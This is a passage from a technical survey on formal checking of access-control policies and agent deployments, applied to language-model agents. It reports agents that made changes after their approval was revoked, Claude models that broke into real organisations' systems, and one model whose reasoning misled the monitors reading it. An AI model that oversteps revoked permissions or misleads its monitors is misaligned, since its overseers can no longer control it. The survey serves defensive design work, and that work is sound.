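Security researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. In January 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on model checking for access control policies. The report covers two older temporal logics that have no way to refer to a coalition. The RW framework (short for "read and write"), by contrast, checks whether a coalition of agents can, directly or indirectly, read or change something. It goes back to *Model-checking access control policies* (Guelev, Ryan and Schobbens, 2004).

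An RW policy consists of yes-or-no facts, such as "Alice reviews paper 1". For each kind of fact, one rule gives the conditions for reading it and another gives the conditions for changing it. The conditions can refer to other facts, so an agent that changes one fact may also change who can read or change others. This lets a policy express delegation and permissions about permissions.

*Synthesising verified access control systems through model checking* (Zhang, Ryan and Guelev, 2008) describes a tool that takes a policy, a coalition and a goal. If the coalition can reach the goal, the tool outputs plans for doing so. It can also convert the policy into XACML, a standard language for access rules, so that an operator can build a working system from the checked policy.

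Koleini (2011), in *Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Access Control Systems*, works through a policy for reviewing conference papers. Three of its rules matter here:

- The chair can appoint a committee member to review a paper, unless that member wrote it.
- A reviewer can resign from a paper.
- Committee members can read the submitted reviews of any paper they did not write, but a reviewer of that paper must submit their own review first.

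The third rule is supposed to stop reviewers from influencing each other. Koleini's tool, PoliVer, found a way around it in which every step obeys the policy. A reviewer resigns, which lets them read the other review. After they read it, the chair reappoints them and they submit their own.

The reviewer gains a permission here by giving up a role. Capability closure cannot express the third rule because preconditions in capability closure can require that an agent has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Operators of AI agents should look for the same pattern wherever a restriction applies only to agents in a role they can leave.

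Another of Koleini's policies lets managers set bonuses for employees who are not managers. Two managers can therefore cooperate, with one resigning so that the other can set their bonus. When Koleini also required the recipient to be a manager at the end, PoliVer found no plan, because only a director can appoint managers. The result depended on whether the forbidden outcome was defined as a manager getting a bonus from a colleague, or as getting one and still being a manager afterward.

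PoliVer's plans contain only actions by coalition members, so a plan it finds may fail if an outsider such as M intervenes. In that respect PoliVer is closer to capability closure than to an ATL check, although it can handle agents losing permissions.

### Plans that include a guess

*Evaluating Access Control Policies through Model Checking* (Zhang, Ryan and Guelev, 2005) gives RW two modes. The assessing mode looks for plans that reach the goal whatever states the system passes through, since legitimate users can't do their jobs by guessing. Because attackers may be willing to guess, the intrusion detection mode also accepts plans in which they guess facts they cannot read. This second mode resembles objective ability, under which a lucky choice of payment channel counts as an attack.

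PoliVer handles guessing differently. It finds a plan first, then marks any step where the coalition has to guess. Koleini shows this with a flawed password policy. To change the password, an agent needs either permission or a bypass flag. It can set the flag only if it lacks the permission and has joined roles A and B. The agent has to know whether it has the permission before it can choose its next step, but the policy lets it check this only while it is in role A and not in role B.

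PoliVer found two plans. In one, the agent joins role A and can read the fact before joining role B. In the other, it joins B first, so it can never read the fact and has to guess. The agent ends up in the same two roles either way, so a reviewer who looked only at its final permissions would miss the difference.

Neither RW nor PoliVer detects what agents can work out from facts they have read. In Koleini's example, Alice sits on a committee and has submitted a paper. She can see how many papers Bob is reviewing and a list of those papers that omits her own. If the list is one paper shorter than the count, she knows that Bob is reviewing her paper. Koleini uses a separate method, based on the logic of knowledge, to find such leaks.

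RW also records what the coalition has learned about each fact, which gives seven possibilities per fact instead of two. Ten facts have about 282 million combinations instead of 1,024. PoliVer doesn't keep this record and was between 3 and 42 times faster than RW on five test questions. It also lets one action change several facts at once, which RW does not. For example, when a reviewer resigns, the reviewers they recruited should lose their roles in the same step. An operator who suspends an AI agent will usually want any access the agent has delegated to be revoked in the same step too.

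### When no program can find every leak

Koleini's checks use a fixed number of people and papers. If agents can create new agents or objects without limit, the set of states is infinite and there may be no method that works in every case. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that lacked it.

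They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. The proof turns a Turing machine into a set of commands. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a program with its own row, and rights represent the symbols on the tape and the position of the machine's head. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new program. One right represents the halting state, so that right leaks exactly when the machine halts.

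Earlier, private information combined with memory made ATL undecidable even for finite models. Here every right is visible, and the difficulty comes from unlimited growth. Some restrictions remove it, while others do not:

| Restriction | Can a program decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nobody can remove rights or delete anything | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
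| Nobody can create new users, programs or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

The second result comes from a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo. The third restriction doesn't suit agents that start helpers, because a command that creates a helper could not also give it permissions. An operator can instead limit how many agents and objects may exist at once, which makes the number of possible permission tables finite. The mediator would have to enforce that limit, since a "cannot force" verdict for four agents doesn't cover a fifth that one of them starts.

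### Handing over control and removing moves

Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, study delegation in a simpler setting. Each variable belongs to exactly one agent, which can set it to true or false. An agent can also give one of its variables to another agent. The transfer leaves the variable's value unchanged.

Suppose a payment goes through when P has set "registered" to true, Q has set "ordered" to true and M has set "hold" to false. At the moment, "hold" is true. In their logic, ◇ with a coalition means that the coalition can make a formula true by setting its own variables while all others keep their values. So

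¬◇_{P,Q} (registered and ordered and ¬hold)

is true, because P and Q cannot release the hold. But

[M gives hold to P] ◇_{P,Q} (registered and ordered and ¬hold)

is also true, because after the transfer P can release it. P and Q cannot take the variable from M, so M decides whether they get this power. Van der Hoek and colleagues call such influence over what others can control "second-order control". The logic also has sequences, choices, tests and loops, so one formula can describe a whole chain of delegations. Checking a formula is PSPACE-complete, the same as in the older logic without transfers.

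Other logics describe an opponent who changes which moves exist. In obstruction logic, which Catta, Leneutre and Malvone introduced in 2023, a "demon" can disable transitions for one step if their total cost stays within a limit. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2025) allows several demons to work together, and *On Angels and Demons* (2026) adds an "angel" that creates transitions within its own cost limit.

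Suppose Q can pay through two channels and a security team can close them, with each closure using one unit. If the team can use only one unit per step, it can close only one channel, and Q sees which one is closed and uses the other. With two units, the team can close both, so Q can never pay. If an angel can open a third channel, two units are no longer enough. An operator could use such a logic to find out how many tools a response team must be able to suspend at once.

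### A revocation that arrives too late

In all these models, a permission ends as soon as someone revokes it, but real permissions may last longer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. The survey covers 435 works and found more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how agents give it up.

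A one-step delay in revoking a permission can reverse a verdict. Suppose M can revoke Q's payment permission in s1 instead of freezing the account. The operator's model treats the revocation as instant, so if Q pays and M revokes in the same step, the run goes to s3, which now means that Q has lost the permission and nothing has been paid. This model has the same structure as the original, so P and Q still cannot force a payment.

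But suppose the payment service checks Q's permission when the request arrives, puts the payment in a queue and carries it out later without checking again. The model then needs two "pending" states, in which a payment is in the queue. Q still has the permission in s4, but M has revoked it in s5.

| State | Q | M | Next state if the service checks once | Next state if it checks again on payment |
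|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | pay | wait | s4 | s4 |
| s1 | pay | revoke | s5 | s5 |
| s4 | wait | wait | s2 (paid) | s2 (paid) |
| s4 | wait | revoke | s2 (paid) | s3 |
| s5 | wait | wait | s2 (paid) | s3 |

If the service checks only once, both pending states lead to a payment whatever M does. The forcing region grows to include s4 and s5, then s1 and finally s0. P and Q can therefore force the payment, and the operator's original verdict was wrong. If the service checks again when it pays, M can stop a pending payment by revoking the permission, and the forcing region is just {s2}.

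The system needs the second check to be safe, because the pending states only make the model accurate. If the model treats every call as taking effect in a single step, the operator can't tell from it which kind of service the firm has.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the second design commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change must verify, in the same indivisible operation as the change itself, that at least one complete justification still holds. A justification requires all of the following:

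- an approval that is still in force;
- facts that the approval relied on and that are still true, such as the contents of a script;
- any earlier steps that had to finish first;
- an exact match between the approved action and the one about to happen;
- a workflow that nobody has cancelled.

All the evidence for an action has to belong to the same justification. Suppose one approval covers version 7 of a supplier's bank details. The details change to version 8, and a manager approves a payment to the new account but then withdraws that approval. A program that checked separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval names the current version would allow the payment, although nobody currently approves paying the new account. Santos-Grueiro proves in Lean that requiring one complete justification prevents this error, provided that the services issuing the evidence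 are honest and every protected change passes through the check. The error occurred only in constructed cases, so it is unclear how common it is in practice.

Published security advisories do document simpler failures. Santos-Grueiro found 17 cases in three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, where an approval did not cover what the software did. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, and carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. A pending state would represent such cases.

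In the other 12 advisories, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the two never matched. One approved command ran with arguments that the approval screen had left out, and one approved file transfer went to a different machine. To represent these cases, a modeller has to correct the action's effect in the transition table. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how often agent products fail in this way.

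### Whether agents notice that an approval has gone

An operator might hope that a well-instructed agent would stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested five language models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the program withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change when the service did not check authority itself:

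| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs that its provider's filter blocked. Without a signal, the agents could not detect some of the permission changes, so not all of these failures reflect carelessness. But even when the agents' ordinary tools could have revealed the permission change, every model made the unauthorised change in more than half of the cases.

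Notices helped all five models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining failures, it had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

Success scores can hide actions that agents take after their permission is revoked. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval just before the first change. In every run that lacked a protective check, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change. They received full marks because τ-bench scores only the final database.

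Coding agents behaved similarly in OpenHands, an open-source framework. Each agent fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. In some runs, the release service withdrew its approval to publish after the agent had read that approval. When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 of their fixes to production without authority, and all 12 fixes passed their tests.

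When the service also checked the approval, it blocked all of these publications. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agents then published to a staging area for which they had separate approval, as instructed. None had looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about this.

LangChain, another agent framework, pauses for a human to approve a call and then runs it without checking whether anything has changed. In tests where an approver or owner changed something during the pause, the unmodified framework ran all 28 waiting calls without authority. With a commit-time check added, it refused all 28. Better training or a clearer prompt could not have prevented these failures, because the model had no turn between the change and the call.

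In the payment model, M's revocation should therefore count as a move that stops Q only if the payment service enforces it, no matter how reliably Q has obeyed notices in tests.

### When approval and payment belong to different services

A single service can check an approval and make a payment in one indivisible operation. This is harder when one service stores the approvals and another makes the payments, because the approval may change while the message between them is in transit. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action. The reservation expires after a set time, and the payment service uses it up as it makes the payment.

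A revocation after that point has no effect until the reservation expires. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. A shorter time limit reduces the risk of a payment after revocation but causes more legitimate actions to fail. With 16 programs working on separate records on one cloud machine, 95.5% of actions finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69% finished in every test.

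The payment model needs a "reserved" state after s4 to represent this. M can still revoke the permission in s4, before the approval service issues the reservation, so P and Q cannot force a payment. But the formula

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G (paid or ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid)

which means that M can still prevent a payment at any time before one has happened, becomes false. In the reserved state, nothing has been paid yet and M can no longer stop it. An operator who relies on M to correct a late mistake should check this formula as well as the one about P and Q.

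### When users change part of an instruction

A user who changes one detail of a task may not want to withdraw the rest of their approval. If a user approves flights for two passengers and then changes the date for passenger B, the approval for passenger A should stand. Commit-time authorization can refuse an outdated action, but it doesn't determine which parts of the old approval to keep.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a graph that records what each approval depends on. Its nodes are the user's instructions, facts from trusted sources such as the current fare, and anything derived from these, such as the total price. Arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it. The closure in this graph runs backwards from an action to everything it relies on, whereas capability closure runs forwards to everything a coalition could gain.

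When the user changes B's date, the program marks the old date and everything that depends on it as invalid, including the flight it had selected for B. The nodes for A don't depend on B's date, so they remain valid. Before the agent's next action, the program looks only at the part of the graph on which that action depends, and it reaches one of three decisions:

- **Authorise:** every necessary fact and approval is present.
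- **Block:** the action breaks a business rule that the user has no power to waive.
- **Repair:** something is missing, and the program asks only for that.

For example, if the user set a $100 limit for B's flight and the new fare is $120, the program asks the user whether to raise B's limit and leaves A's approval unchanged. Some consequences need separate approval even if they stay within a limit. Before the agent uses a $500 non-refundable certificate for a $348 fare, the user has to agree to lose the remaining $152.

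The program also avoids redundant requests. Suppose it needs a missing fare to calculate a price and then a total, and the user must also approve a seat. The program asks only for the fare and the seat approval, because it can work out the price and total itself. Wang and colleagues prove that it chooses the smallest set of requests that covers everything missing at that point, although the answers may lead to further requests.

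They tested the method with three language models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and report that it consistently improved both the safety of the agents' actions and their success at the tasks. The method relies on a developer to specify the dependencies correctly. If the developer forgot that B's hotel booking depends on the flight date, the old approval for the hotel would remain valid after the change.

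In a game model, the user is an outsider whose instructions can remove the agents' permissions during a run. In the airline example, the modeller would store the approvals for A and B as separate facts in the state, so a change to B's date would remove only the agents' permission to book for B. The model should include the dependencies the software actually enforces, mistakes included, because a coalition can still use a permission that the software wrongly keeps after a change.

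## Applying the check to language-model agents

The tools, approvals and queues of a deployment are ordinary software, so a modeller can describe them with states and transitions. The language models that use them are harder to describe, because their next call depends on their whole context and partly on chance, and nobody can list the possible contexts or predict the response to each. The ATL check can still give a sound verdict on such agents, because the modeller only has to specify which calls the coalition members can make.

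### What the check needs to know about coalition members

The program checks every combination of actions available to P and Q in every state to decide whether they can force a payment. A "cannot force" verdict therefore covers any rule the two language models might follow, including one that an attacker has planted in an email. The operator doesn't have to describe the models' training, instructions or goals. If the firm replaces the model behind Q with a newer one and keeps Q's permissions the same, the verdict still holds, but the firm would have to repeat any tests of Q's behaviour.

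Because language models choose partly at random, the operator should also confirm ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid, which is true only if M can prevent payment even after a lucky guess like those in the two-channel game.

The check raises false alarms because it covers every rule. It may find an attack that takes a dozen calls in an order that current models would never produce. But an operator who dismisses the alarm for that reason is relying on a prediction about the models' behaviour, and has to revisit that prediction with each new model.

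### Which parts of the system count as defence

A coalition's strategy has to work whatever the outsiders do, even if they make the best possible reply at every step. The check therefore assumes that an outsider with a freeze permission notices every fraudulent account and freezes it in time. This assumption is reasonable for a program that always refuses certain calls, but M is a language model and may miss an account or freeze it too late.

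Language models don't always play a winning strategy, even when they have a simple one. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents often failed to prevent harm even when they had the means to. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy whatever the others bid. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid its exact valuation in only 3.3% of trials.

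What a monitor reads can also mislead it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed this incident because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and the harm wasn't real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

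The operator should therefore include any language-model monitor in the coalition when checking for a forbidden outcome. The payment model then fails the check, so the firm needs a block enforced in code. If the payment service refuses every payment to an account without a recorded approval, Q's "pay" in s1 leads back to s1, and P, Q and M cannot reach s2 even by acting together.

The same reasoning applies to other parts of the deployment:

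| Part of the deployment | What the check assumes if it is an outsider | Where to put it when checking for a forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model monitor | It stops every attack it has the power to stop | In the coalition |
| Human approver | They never approve anything by mistake | In the coalition, unless the operator accepts this assumption |
| Service that sometimes fails | It fails whenever a failure would stop the attack | In the coalition |
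| Website or email sender | It never sends anything that helps the attack | In the coalition |
| Refusal rule in code | Nothing, because it has no choices | In the transition table |

The unreliable service is easy to model incorrectly. If the modeller adds the payment interface as an agent that can "work" or "fail" and leaves it outside the coalition, P and Q cannot force any payment, because the interface might fail every time. This result is correct for the model but useless to the operator, who can't rely on an outage to stop fraud.

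If the coalition includes everything that makes choices, the check only has to determine whether some run reaches a forbidden state, and an older temporal logic is enough for that. ATL is useful when the operator has a reason to trust some outsider, or wants to know whose help the system's safety depends on.

For an outcome that the operator wants, the optimistic assumption is that the coalition will find a strategy that forces it if one exists. The formula that P and Q can force an approved payment may be true because such a strategy exists, even if the language models never find it.

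### What resists a finite model

Most of the difficulty comes from what surrounds the agents:

- **Free text:** A payment call may include a reference field. With 20 letters, that field alone allows about 2 × 10²⁸ different calls.
- **Files:** An agent can write almost anything to a shared file, and another agent may act on it much later.
- **The web:** Strangers can change a page between two visits, so the same call can return different results.
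- **Generated code:** "Run a program" is one entry in a list of tools, but the program may do anything that its surroundings allow, including calling the payment interface directly.
- **New agents:** An agent that can start helpers adds players that the model doesn't contain.
- **Unrecorded channels:** Agents may communicate through calendars, log files or the timing of their actions.

These problems affect some checks more than others. The full-information check already assumes that coalition members see everything, so an unrecorded chat channel between P and Q cannot change its result, but an unrecorded route to the payment system can, because it gives the coalition a new action. If an agent can run code, the modeller should therefore list what the code can reach and change, since the tool's name gives little indication of either.

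### Grouping calls into classes

Modellers make such systems finite by abstraction, which means treating many different calls or situations as one. The direction rule for permission changes shows which simplifications are safe:

| Difference between the model and the real system | Possible error in the check |
|---|---|
| The coalition has extra moves | False alarm |
| The coalition lacks some of its real moves | Missed attack |
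| The outsiders have extra moves | Missed attack |
| The outsiders lack some of their real moves | False alarm |

A modeller who is unsure should add moves for the coalition and remove moves from the outsiders. If one class contains calls with different results, the program should use the result that favours the coalition. Similarly, when states are grouped, a coalition move counts as available if it is available in at least one state of the group, while an outsider's move must be available in all of them.

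As an example, take a firm with two registered accounts, A and B. A human has approved A but not B, and "paid" still means that a payment has gone to an unapproved account. Q can pay any amount to either. Two possible ways of grouping Q's calls are by payee and by amount:

| Call | Class if grouped by payee | Class if grouped by amount | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €40 to A | Approved payee | Small payment | No |
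| Pay €40 to B | Unapproved payee | Small payment | Yes |
| Pay €9,000 to A | Approved payee | Large payment | No |
| Pay €9,000 to B | Unapproved payee | Large payment | Yes |

Grouping by payee is safe. It merges countless amounts, but all calls in a class have the same effect on the label "paid".

Grouping payments by amount can hide the forbidden outcome. Suppose every small payment in the firm's records went to A, so the modeller makes "small payment" lead to a harmless state. The operator then blocks large payments, and the check reports that Q cannot force a forbidden payment. The real Q can still pay €40 to B, because that call counts as a small payment, which the modeller assumed was harmless.

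The right grouping depends on the rule. If the operator wanted to forbid payments above €5,000 instead, the modeller should group payments by amount, because grouping them by payee would hide the violation. The grouping also has to use the data that the payment service acts on. If the service sends money to an account number and ignores the supplier's name, the modeller has to group by account number.

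### When the answer is "unknown"

An operator can find out whether a grouping is too coarse by checking two versions of the model. The first is generous to the coalition, as described above. The second is strict: the coalition has only those moves and results that the grouping guarantees, and the outsiders have every move they might have. For the formula ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid, the combined verdicts are:

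| Generous model | Strict model | Verdict on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot force | Cannot force | False |
| Can force | Can force | True |
| Can force | Cannot force | Unknown |

The fourth combination is impossible, because whatever the coalition can force in the strict model it can also force in the generous one.

When calls are grouped by amount, a small payment may go to B in the generous model, so the coalition can force the forbidden outcome. In the strict model it cannot, because neither class guarantees a payment to B. The verdict is therefore "unknown". If the modeller then splits small payments by payee, one class contains only payments to B, and the verdict becomes "true". Until someone refines the model this way, the operator should treat "unknown" as a failed check.

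Jamroga and colleagues develop a version of ATL that allows any number of truth values and includes this kind of abstraction as a special case. An "unknown" can also arise when a monitor has recorded only the beginning of a run, or when a search has stopped after a fixed number of steps. A further value, "inconsistent", can mark facts on which two databases conflict. The computation needed for checking grows only linearly with the number of truth values. Jamroga and colleagues translate the problem into ordinary ATL checks, so an operator can use an existing tool such as MCMAS.

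### Making the model true by refusing other calls

Even a careful modeller may overlook a call. A mediator between the agents and their tools can make this harmless by refusing every call that the model doesn't contain. For each call, the mediator would:

1. sort the call into one of the model's classes, or refuse it if none fits;
2. look up whether the agent may make such a call in the current state;
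3. pass the call on or refuse it;
4. update the state according to the tool's result.

With the mediator in place, a call that the modeller forgot fails, and someone may complain that the agents can't do their work. Without the mediator, the coalition could make that call and the check would miss it. The mediator can also remove free text altogether. For example, Q could pick a payee from a list, and the mediator could write the payment reference.

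This works only if no call can bypass the mediator. An agent that runs its own code needs an environment whose only exit is the mediator, and the environment then enforces part of the model. Agenra's certificates for policy changes rely on the same condition. The mediator's record of the current state must also be accurate, or it will act on lapsed approvals. The mediator controls only which calls go through, so the model is still wrong if a tool does something its description omits.

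*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name with such a mediator built in. A language model drafts formal rules from a written policy, and people review them. One airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. For each task, the agent writes a plan with states, conditions and tool calls. An automated verifier then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

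The agent doesn't have to follow the plan. A monitor written in ordinary code checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. When a call is blocked, the agent consults the plan for another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. It had no violations, while each of the four alternatives they tried had some in every set of tasks. It also completed more tasks without a violation. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

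| Tasks | Completed without a violation, best alternative | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long computer tasks | 11.6% | 18.6% |

In a test with two other models on the airline tasks, verified plans alone left 12 and 22 violations, and adding the monitor removed them all. The monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, so it should leave none if it works correctly.

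It is harder to know whether the rules match the written policy. He and colleagues spent a few hours formalising and reviewing the rules for each set of tasks, but still found wrong or missing rules when they audited the results. They also assume that the tools behave as described. If a tool's result contradicts its description, the monitor stops the run, but by then the tool has already acted.

Soteria checks the calls of one agent at a time. To apply it to P, Q and M, the firm would need one monitor with a shared record of all three agents' calls, because P's registration matters for Q's payment.

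### What refusals do to the agents' work

The operator also has to know whether the agents can still finish their tasks, because a mediator that refuses everything is safe but useless. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights an experiment in which a safety check stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks without breaking a rule.

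*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,970 trials on airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some trials, a verifier checked each action and could send it back for revision. After the verifier intervened, the agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the complex retail tasks. Many violations involved made-up customer identifiers, which let the agents skip an identity check.

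Three details limit what this result implies for a mediator:

- The verifier was not a fixed rule in code. It was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.
- After three attempts in one turn, the system accepted the agent's last proposal even if the verifier had rejected it. The verifier could therefore delay an unsafe action without stopping it.
- The 94% may not be a share of actions. The abstract describes it that way, but the introduction calls it a share of trials, which fits the study's definition of how often the verifier intervened.

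So the study shows that weak models recover badly from rejections, but not that agents can get around a refusal that code enforces. Soteria's results suggest that an agent can still do useful work after a refusal if it has a verified plan to fall back on. The two studies used different models and task versions, so their completion rates are not directly comparable.

The survey covers 38 studies and grades the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. It rates the evidence as moderate for two claims and very low for the other seven, including the result from Sah and colleagues. A very low rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two claims rated moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety test, and that language models can translate sentences into temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time.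 The grading is fairly lenient, because the survey starts each claim at "high", whereas the medical guidelines it adapts start observational studies at "low".

### Models learned from logs

An operator could try to learn a model from records of what the agents did instead of writing one by hand. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this by reducing each recorded situation to a few yes-or-no facts and counting how often one combination follows another. In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so that step has a probability of 16.85% in the model. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

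While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the probability that it will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either warns the agent or stops it. In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results at the strictest threshold were:

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 14.07% | 47.74% |
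| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

These models were rough estimates from 30 recorded runs per task. The researchers calculated that a strong statistical guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

A Markov chain can estimate the probability of a payment, which ATL cannot do. But the estimate is only valid for the permissions the agents had when the operator recorded the runs. Suppose an account reached s1 in 100 runs, and M froze it in 90 of them while Q paid it in 10. The learned probability of a payment from s1 is 10%. If the operator then revokes M's permission to freeze the account, the operator cannot tell from the logs how often Q would have paid in the 90 runs that ended with a freeze. Q might have paid in all of them or none, so the new probability could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

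Granting a permission causes the opposite problem, because the logs contain no examples of the new action. ProbGuard assigns a small probability to unobserved steps that a developer has marked as possible, but this is a statistical convention, not evidence about the new tool. Adding or removing a tool may also change what the agent does in states where it wouldn't use that tool, because a language model's context usually includes the list of tools.

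Unlike ProbGuard, *AgentGuard* (2025) updates its model while the agent is running. It uses a Markov decision process, which represents actions separately from chance, so the operator could delete a revoked action from the model. But like ProbGuard, it can learn how agents use a new permission only by observing them use it. A game model can include the permission before anyone grants it, so the operator should use one to decide whether to make the change, and collect new logs before trusting any probabilities.

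### How close published checks come

Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, uses the same idea as the ATL check for coalition members. The framework describes the software around an agent as a finite-state machine and treats the language model as a component that may give any answer. It then checks rules about memory, tool calls, add-on skills and human approval in linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold on every run. In ATL, such a rule for the payment deployment would be

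⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ¬paid

The original payment model fails this check even with the freeze, because M might not use it. AgentVerify's method therefore counts something as a defence only if the surrounding software enforces it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists AgentVerify among the studies with a high risk of bias.

Nobody seems to have published an ATL check of a working team of language-model agents. The evidence for this is limited, since it includes only one query of a preprint server, which returned none, and the following indirect signs:

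- *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found two studies that verify multi-agent systems, AgentVerify and one on robots that share out tasks. Neither uses ATL. The survey is incomplete, however, because a repeat search turned up 11 relevant works that it had missed.
- *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports no known use of strategic logics to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol.
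- Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes MCMAS as part of a tradition older than language-model agents, and uses a different method to find conflicts between such agents.

Aruta and colleagues use language models to help the checker by translating rules and proposing strategies, but they do not check language-model agents. The case for applying ATL to language-model agents therefore rests on ATL's definitions and on results for other systems, not on past use with these agents.

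According to the survey, ATL is undecidable for agents that have memory and can't see each other's reasoning. The full-information check avoids this problem but raises some false alarms.

### When the assumed permissions are wrong

All of these methods depend on the assumption that the list of available actions is complete. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which such an assumption was wrong. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Every prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

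A game model based on those prompts would have had no action for reaching an outside system. The check would have reported that the agent could not reach one, although in the test environment it could. Checking larger coalitions would not have helped, because each incident involved a single instance of Claude working alone. The game model would have omitted a move the coalition really had, which is the kind of error that leads to missed attacks.

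According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. One incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have exposed the problem sooner.

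The operator of the payment deployment can test the table in the same way. Someone should attempt the calls that the table excludes from each agent's own account and confirm that the system refuses them. For example, P should be unable to pay, and a program that Q runs should be unable to reach the payment service directly. Such tests can't cover routes that nobody has thought of, so the network should also block every connection except the one to the mediator. The operator should repeat the tests after each configuration change, including a supplier's changes.

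In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been told that they were offline. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Under either explanation, an ATL check needs the open connection added to its table, because a coalition member may use any action it has, whatever it believes about its surroundings.
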